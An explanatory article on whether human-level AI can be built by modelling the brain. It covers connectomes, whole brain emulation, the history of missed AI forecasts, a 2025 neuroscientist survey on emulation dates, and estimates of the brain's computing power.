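# Human-level AI by brain modelling: why the goal has not been reached

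## What it means to build human-level AI by modelling the brain

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Brain modelling is one proposed way to build it. It means making a computer model of a brain, at any level of detail, in the hope that a model close enough to a human brain would think roughly as a human does. Scientists and companies have promised such machines since the 1950s, but none of this work has produced human-level AI. Governments have paid for some of it, most famously through the European Union's Human Brain Project.

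People disagree about whether today's AI systems have reached human level. Engineers built these systems by means other than brain modelling, so even if the systems have reached human level, that does not show that brain modelling has achieved it.

### Neurons, synapses and their numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and affect one another through junctions called synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A neuron adds up its inputs and fires a spike when they reach a threshold. The spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, to a synapse, where it causes a small voltage change in the next cell. This change makes the next cell more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. *State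 of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes, however, that few neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seem to spike at all, and that its motor neurons probably send smoothly graded signals instead.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. It can be written as a table in which the entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Most entries are zero. In the fruit fly's brain, only about 0.01% of neuron pairs have a synapse between them. The table doesn't include each synapse's strength and delay, or how the receiving cell responds.

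Four animals recur in this field, and their neuron counts show how far apart they stand.

| Animal | Neurons (approx.) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 460 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 |

A method that works on a fly therefore has to be scaled up twice more, each time by a factor of several hundred or more. The figures depend on the source and on what is counted. Zanichelli and colleagues give the worm 300 neurons, while the usual count is 302. The fly figure covers only the brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that runs to its body, which together have over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

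The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that this sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the population average. Goriely found only one other study, of five elderly women, which used the same counting technique and gives a range of 61 to 73 billion for the average. This uncertainty matters little to a project that has to scale up its methods a thousandfold in any case.

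An animal with more neurons is not necessarily more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. They found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has only about 6 billion. Humans have about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number, which is one reason people who want to copy intelligence want to copy the brain's wiring.

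### The argument for copying, and what it takes for granted

The case for the programme is that the human brain is a physical object that produces intelligence. A machine that copied the brain's workings closely enough should therefore produce intelligence too, even if nobody could explain how.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put the point in terms of computability in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that supplied much of the field's later vocabulary. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised mathematical model of a computer, can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is a function of that kind, a computer can compute it. They add that this, even if true, does not show that the computation is feasible.

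Modelling the brain appeals partly because it might let a builder create intelligence without first explaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They argue that a builder who knew all the parts and their interactions could in principle run a working copy without any insight into where the intelligence comes from. In practice, they expect builders to need a fair amount of understanding, because without theory nobody knows which data to collect.

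The argument depends on copying the brain "closely enough". It assumes that researchers know which details matter, can measure them, and can tell when the copy works.

Builders assume that at some level between the atom and the whole organ, finer detail stops mattering, so none of them proposes to copy every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers have it, which is why a programmer can reproduce an old machine by copying its stored bits and its logic while ignoring the currents in its transistors. Scale separation fails in turbulent fluids because small eddies alter the large flow, and nobody can predict the flow without simulating the eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence.

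They also polled the experts at their 2007 workshop. Most placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolites inside each cell. Two thought that builders might have to model protein complexes, at least at first. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the question as open, and suggested that a model may need to include hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the glial cells that surround neurons, among other details.

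Measuring the brain is also difficult, partly because some measurements require a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues write that, as of September 2025, no method had captured individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Even less can be measured of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, often outside the mapped synapses. Sensors exist for a small fraction of the hundreds of substances involved. Teams have to guess what they cannot measure, or adjust it until the model looks right.

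A finished human-level machine would be easy to judge, because people could give it human work to do. For a long time before that, however, the model would do nothing that resembles intellectual work, and only comparison with a real brain could show whether the project was on course. Zanichelli and colleagues find no standard criteria for that comparison. They also point out that different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce much the same overall activity, so a good match with recordings does not prove that the model's internal mechanism is right.

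### Simulation and emulation

Two machines can behave alike for different reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for mimicking a system's outward results and "emulation" for mimicking, at some chosen level of description, the internal causes that produce those results.

They also give a strict version. Take a system whose state *x* changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f*, under inputs *I*, and whose outputs *O* depend on the state:

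*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if *F* is also the same as the system's rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Requiring the outputs to match this closely is too strict for brains, which probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original might have.

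Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

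The example is convincing about copying a particular person, but it is weaker as an argument about intelligence in general. A machine could do human work well without having anyone's memories, and could learn from far more than one diary. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for brain emulation include this distinction. "Species generic brain emulation" requires the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without reproducing a particular person, while the next level up requires the memories and skills of one individual. Human-level AI would need only the lower level, and strictly speaking it would not need an emulation at all.

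In ordinary usage "simulation" also covers the running of any neural model, and companies are free with the word "emulation".

### From copying a brain to borrowing from one

The startup Eon Systems is taking one of the more ambitious approaches. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross on the idea: "Copy a biological brain, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse, and run it." Eon says it has connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

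The brain model behind the demonstration comes from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Shiu is an Eon scientist who also co-wrote the 2025 survey. The model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, assumes neurons are silent until stimulated, and largely omits neuromodulation. So "emulation" describes the company's goal better than its current model. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by another co-author of the survey, says a viable emulation must include the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. According to the essay, no existing model has all of these.

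A detailed simulation includes a lot of biology without copying any individual brain. The Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its neurons have branching shapes and ion channels, the pores through which electrical current enters and leaves a cell. The team had no map of the real wiring, so an algorithm placed synapses wherever the branches of two model neurons came close together, then removed many of them until the density matched measurements. The result is a statistically plausible piece of rat cortex.

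Other researchers copy only the brain's wiring and leave the rest to machine learning. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 units from microscopists' reconstruction of the wiring in the fly's visual system. The reconstruction did not include properties such as the strength of a single synapse, so the team set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips. After training, the units had several of the response properties that experimenters had already measured in the corresponding cells of real flies.

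Brain-inspired AI is at the far end. It borrows an idea from neuroscience without trying to copy a brain. Examples include artificial neural networks, which have simplified units and simple connection patterns, and the language models behind today's chatbots. Asimov Press compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and muscle.

### The steps of a brain-modelling project

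A serious attempt to copy a brain would have to record its activity, map its wiring, and build, run and test a model of it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how these steps fit together.

Researchers record neural activity first because mapping destroys the tissue. They use a microscope to watch neurons containing molecules that glow when a cell is active, or they insert fine electrodes that pick up individual spikes from hundreds to thousands of cells. They also switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what changes elsewhere. These perturbation experiments can show which neurons drive others, while recording alone shows only which are active together. The team uses the recordings to set the model's parameters and, if it holds some back, to check the model's predictions later.

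After the animal dies, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Ideally the connectome and the recordings come from the same animal, but such pairs are very rare.

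To build the model, the team decides how detailed to make the neurons. The simplest choice is the point neuron, which has no shape, sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. More detailed models track the ion channels in each part of the cell. Synapses can have fixed strengths, or their strengths can change with activity, a process called plasticity that neuroscientists think underlies learning. The team then tunes the unknown numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Without recordings, it has to infer these numbers from anatomy, which leaves many undetermined.

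Running the model takes memory and computing speed, which engineers usually measure in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. The model also needs something to sense and control, so some teams give it a simulated body in a simulated world. A team with a big enough computer can run a model without having completed the earlier steps. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran one with as many neurons as a human brain, but according to Asimov Press, they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

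The team tests the model by comparing its activity with recordings not used to fit it, and the simulated body's behaviour with the animal's. Where they differ, the cause may be a missing synapse, a parameter the data did not determine, or a neuron model that was too simple, and the team has to measure more to find out which.

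## Predictions of human-level machines since the 1950s and how they turned out

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the first electronic computers, and many of those dates have passed. Some forecasters planned to build such machines by modelling the brain. Others, including Herbert Simon, planned to write programs that manipulate symbols such as words and logical formulas and have no counterpart to neurons. The table separates these approaches because a missed date counts against brain modelling only if the forecaster was relying on it.

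| Who and when | Claim | Due | Route | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer will fool about 30% of judges in a short typed conversation | 2000 | Programming and teaching a machine | Missed |
| US Navy, on Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | A machine that reads and writes; later ones that walk, talk and are conscious | About a year for the first, no date for the rest | Brain modelling, much simplified | The first machine learned to classify simple images |
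| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Symbolic programs | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI substantially solved | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s | Mainly symbolic programs | Missed |
| Hugo de Garis, 1990s | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Brain-inspired: evolved networks | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Working software models of human intelligence, then a machine that passes the Turing test | Mid-2020s, then 2029 | Brain modelling, with other AI methods | No such model of the brain; 2029 still to come |
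| Henry Markram, 2009 | A simulation of the human brain | 2019 | Brain modelling | Missed |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | An emulation of a mouse brain | About 2028 | Brain modelling | Not yet due |

### What the forecasters were relying on

The perceptron was a network of simplified neurons whose connections changed as it learned. The *New York Times* reported on 8 July 1958 that the Navy had demonstrated it in Washington. An IBM computer simulating the network had learned to tell marks on the left from marks on the right after about fifty attempts. The Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be aware of their own existence. It gave a date and a cost only for the first step, a perceptron that could read and write, which it expected to build in about a year for about $100,000.

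Simon made his forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps. They compared the programs with people who talked aloud as they worked, so in one sense they were modelling human thought, though not the brain. Minsky's forecast, in his theory of computation textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), was that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

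Simon and Minsky both predicted dates that proved wrong, but neither was relying on a copy of the brain, so the record of missed deadlines doesn't by itself show that brain modelling is a worse route than the others. Given that record, a confident date from a leading researcher is weak evidence of when human-level machines will arrive.

At a research laboratory near Kyoto, de Garis planned to use special hardware to evolve small neural networks by trial and selection, then assemble thousands of them into a brain for a robot kitten. He did not copy any animal's wiring, and his goal was well short of human-level AI. His project is relevant here because he promised a brain with a specific number of neurons by 2001 and did not deliver it by then.

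Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, set out his dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected researchers to learn the brain's working principles region by region and turn them into software. In 2010 he said that people would understand those principles within two decades, or by about 2030. He separately forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give as an example of a prediction that can be checked without rewording. Language models have already passed some short versions of the test, but they are not models of a brain, so Kurzweil's date could prove correct even if the machine that passes is not built by the method he expected.

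Markram, a neuroscientist, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009 that his team could simulate the human brain within ten years. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* checked the claim exactly ten years later and found that he had not succeeded. The Decoder reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, a deadline nearly as firm. The company has not said how closely the emulation must match a mouse, and unless it does, people will be able to dispute in 2028 whether it has succeeded.

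### Von Neumann's letter and the Lighthill report

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first computers, doubted this approach before any of the forecasts in the table were made. He had become interested in the brain through Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had described neurons as simple logical switches. On 29 November 1946 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Von Neumann wrote that they had chosen "the most complicated object under the sun" by starting with the human nervous system.

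He complained first that the tools for studying the brain were too crude. Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, quotes him comparing the use of neurological methods to trying to understand ENIAC, a computer that filled a room, with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no way of intervening "more delicate than playing with a fire hose". He added that the brain's electrical signals were closely linked to hormones, so even a full account of its switches would leave something out.

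Von Neumann's other complaint was about logic. McCulloch and Pitts, building on Turing, had shown that networks of very simple neurons could in principle carry out any computation that someone could specify exactly. Von Neumann thought this made the brain harder to understand, because watching such behaviour does not reveal which network is producing it. In his view, only work at the level of cells could settle that. In 1948, according to Lamm, McCulloch similarly observed that his results proved what neural networks could compute without explaining how the nervous system achieved any particular result.

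Von Neumann proposed first gaining a complete understanding of something far simpler, namely viruses, including the bacteriophages that infect bacteria. Viruses are smaller than a cell, and their basic property is that they reproduce. In his 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, he still described natural organisms as "much less well understood in detail" than artificial machines.

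He went on to work out in the abstract how a machine could copy itself. One part builds whatever a list of instructions describes, another copies the list without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy. Cells treat DNA in much the same way, both copying it and using it as instructions. He had answered the simpler question within a few years, though with mathematics rather than a reconstructed virus.

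Electron microscopy and perturbation experiments have since weakened his first objection. The logical objection still applies to any team that judges its model only by what the model does.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, raised a different kind of doubt in 1973. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him to review AI to help it decide what to fund. Lighthill, in *Artificial Intelligence*, offered the review as the impression of a lay person after two months of reading and of talking and writing to researchers. He sorted the field into three categories:

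- A, advanced automation, which covered practical applications;
- B, building robots, which was also meant as a bridge between A and C;
- C, computer studies of the central nervous system, in support of neurophysiology and psychology.

Lighthill approved of advanced automation (A) in principle and supported computer-based research on the central nervous system (C). He was much harsher about building robots (B), and he wrote that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact once promised. The British government used his report to justify ending its support for AI research at most universities.

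Lighthill put computer models of the nervous system in their own category, C, and treated them as a way to learn about brains. A project to build human-level AI by modelling the brain starts in C but aims for a result in A, advanced automation, so it needs the bridge between the two, which he thought was failing. He was an outsider who formed this view quickly, and he was judging the work of his day. *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) printed his view alongside comments from four researchers, including Donald Michie, who led work on robots at Edinburgh and rejected the verdict.

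### Studies of past AI forecasts

A list of famous failures is a poor sample of predictions, because people remember the boldest claims. Armstrong and Sotala tried to be more systematic by using a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered these from the literature for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

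Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Looser wording required judgement. For example, someone who said in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" might have meant 2030, or some time between 2000 and 2030, with a midpoint of 2015. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the collection includes a forecast he made in 2007 and no longer stands by, that AI would arrive in 2207.

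The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The largest group, 34 of the 95 forecasts, predicted human-level machines 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

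Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for predictions based on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further argument, as a list of experts. The same people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

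Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts using a version of the data edited by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. The group's categories separate people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-like abilities, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
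| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, as Armstrong warned, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the people working directly towards AGI were clearly more optimistic than other AI researchers. This may be because they know more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

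AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut the 95 predictions to 65. The group removed duplicates, survey results that the original dataset had counted as single predictions, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some predictions it knew were missing. It then recorded the latest year by which a person seemed to think AI unlikely (median 2033) and the earliest year by which the person seemed to think it likely (median 2037).

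Forecasts made before and after 2000 placed AI similar distances into the future, and the correlation between a forecast's year and its distance was only 0.13. But the six forecasts made before 1980 all placed it less than the overall median of 30 years ahead. This would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, so early forecasters were more optimistic, at least those who published dates.

People who published dates may not have been typical. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* also lists a survey from the 1970s in which 67 researchers in AI and computer science were "not especially optimistic". When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates and the rest roughly matched. The typical difference was around a decade. People with surprising views have more reason to announce them. Removing duplicates does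 not correct this bias, and the reworked data still depend on which statements someone noticed and recorded.

Neither analysis compares forecasts based on brain modelling with the rest, but Armstrong and Sotala suggest why such forecasts might be better than most. They argue that people can forecast work fairly well when it needs only time and money, but hardly at all when it needs new ideas. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive when computers matched some number measured in the brain, without showing that no new ideas were needed. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought that predictions about whole brain emulation were among the few that argued this convincingly. If they were right, the date of emulation would depend on budgets and engineering. But that requires knowing what has to be copied, and neuroscientists do not agree on this.

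### The 2025 survey of neuroscientists

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, mostly about memory. They also asked when someone would first emulate the whole brain of a roundworm, of a mouse and of a human. An emulation counted only if its responses were indistinguishable from those of the original brain. No current model meets that standard, even for the worm.

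Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have done it. The medians were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The team invited two groups. The first had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 of the 273 people with working email addresses replied (12.1%). The second had abstracts in the booklets of Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3%). Response rates were low even with rewards of $75 and $20, and only 230 people finished the whole survey. The invitation described the subject as the neuroscience of memory and did not mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for emulation were especially keen to take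 part. People who ignored the email may still have held different views, and Cosyne represents only one part of neuroscience.

The median 50% year for a human was 2125, meaning that half the respondents chose that year or earlier and half chose that year or later. The median is a sensible summary here because one of the options was "Never", which can't be averaged with a year. It does not mean that neuroscientists as a whole have calculated even odds for 2125.

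The years are also less precise than they look, because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 and someone who expected it in 2135 would both have had to choose 2125.

A median can also hide a split in opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemicals and cold would keep enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some of its long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

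The split matters for emulation because the respondents disagreed about what a copy must contain. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Most thought a copy could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules, and most thought it would need structures about 500 nanometres across. They did not clearly agree about the scales in between. Brain modelling therefore still faces a scientific question, and Armstrong and Sotala thought people could hardly predict when questions of that kind would be answered.

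One survey result is often misread. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory emulate an animal's brain, including its memories, from a structural map of that brain and recordings made in other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62%. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* misreported the 40% as the chance of ever emulating a human brain. Only about a tenth of respondents put that chance below 10%.

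The survey's organisers have a stake in the subject. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association whose board includes Kendziorra. Kendziorra also runs a company that offers to preserve people after death, and McKenzie works for a brain-preservation charity. The organisers chose the survey's questions and the background information that came before them.

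Neuroscientists can say which measurements are difficult today, but they have no completed emulations from which to learn how long one takes. Drawing on research into expert judgement, Armstrong and Sotala list one-off problems and a lack of feedback among the conditions under which experts tend to do badly, and both apply here. The median date for the worm was about 21 years after the survey, within the range of 16 to 25 years where many earlier AI forecasts had clustered. The ten-year steps may partly explain this overlap, but it is still a reason for caution about even the easiest of the three targets.

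The dates are more useful for showing how far bold claims depart from opinion in the field. Eon's target for a mouse is about 2028, but the median survey respondent put the chance of success at 10% only by 2045. A company may know something that these neuroscientists did not know in 2024, but it would have to show that with evidence other than a target date.

Researchers who study emulation are more optimistic than the survey's respondents. In an article of May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which one of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, had helped to write. According to the article, scientists estimate that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly could take three to eight years (2029 to 2034, counting from the article), while a human emulation is probably "a few decades away".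 The survey's median respondent did not expect an emulation of even the much simpler worm until 2045.

This gap may arise partly because the two groups disagree on how closely a model must match a brain to count as an emulation. It may also depend on who was asked. People who write a roadmap for a technology have usually chosen to work on it, just as AGI researchers chose AGI, and the AGI researchers' optimism in the earlier data did not guarantee accuracy. The fly will be the first real test of the more optimistic view. If no convincing fly emulation exists by 2034, the estimate of a few decades for a human will look much less credible.

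## Computing power: estimates for the brain and brain-sized simulations

Many forecasters predicted when human-level machines would arrive by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, then working out when a computer that fast would be cheap enough to use. They had decades of price records for the second step, but far less evidence for the first, which depended on how much computation neurons do.

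A fast enough computer still needs the right program. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil both accepted this but argued separately that the software would follow.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's synapses

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do something like its job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. He assumed that each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take

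1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that factor and got 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, instructions a second for the brain.

Both halves of the calculation are doubtful. The retina also adapts to different lighting, anticipates motion and signals when something expected fails to appear, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that neural networks trained to predict the output of real retinal cells would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He is very unsure of these numbers, and the networks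 may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

How much bigger the brain is than the retina also depends on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith finds factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain. Using the figures from the neural networks instead gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

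Moravec checked his estimate against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two should have been well matched, and they were. But Moravec had no independent measurement of how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess, so the check adds little.

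His figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second was for efficient programs that would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without simulating them. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one, so a brain model could need much more computing power.

Moravec's figure rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, as he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10<sup>12</sup>. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could build such a machine in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In the mid-1980s he used the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume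 instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave 10<sup>14</sup>, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

Between the last two forecasts, the required speed rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had started to fall faster. These dates are not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of the required speed. Moravec believed that computer performance was doubling every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, an estimate ten times too low makes the date little more than three years too early.

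Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each. He assumed that every connection could act once every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. The result is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, the "20 million billion calculations per second" that he gives in Edge's *The Singularity*. He also gave an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup>, which allows 1,000 calculations for each signal that crosses a synapse. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he expects $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by around 2020.

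That forecast was too optimistic. In 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. This is about a thousandth of what Kurzweil expected for the same money, but ten times what Moravec, in the mid-1980s, had expected $10,000 to buy by 2020 or 2030. The comparison is rough because the forecasters counted different kinds of operation. Still, the hardware Moravec thought human-level robots would need arrived on time, but nobody had built such robots.

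### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any intellectual task that a brain can do, given the right program. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to get a representative sample.

His main calculation multiplies three quantities.

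| Quantity | Low | High | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | Most neurons are quiet most of the time |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | A spike does little more than raise or lower the next cell's voltage |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10<sup>13</sup>** | **10<sup>17</sup>** | |

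The first two quantities give 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events a second. Carlsmith's firing rate is much lower than in many earlier estimates, which accounts for most of his disagreement with Kurzweil. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they cannot all keep this up, because spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often suggest higher rates, but experimenters may mostly record the most active cells and miss the silent ones.

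The third quantity is harder to defend. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the effect is more complicated, for example if it depends on the receiving neuron's current voltage.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons again comes to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. At 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the computer could run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations of 1952, which track sodium and potassium ions moving through the cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this more detail than necessary.

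Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes behind it are slower than spikes, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. He also assumes that neuromodulation and other kinds of signalling add little to the total, because they are mostly slower or less precisely targeted than spikes, even though they may be essential to how the brain works.

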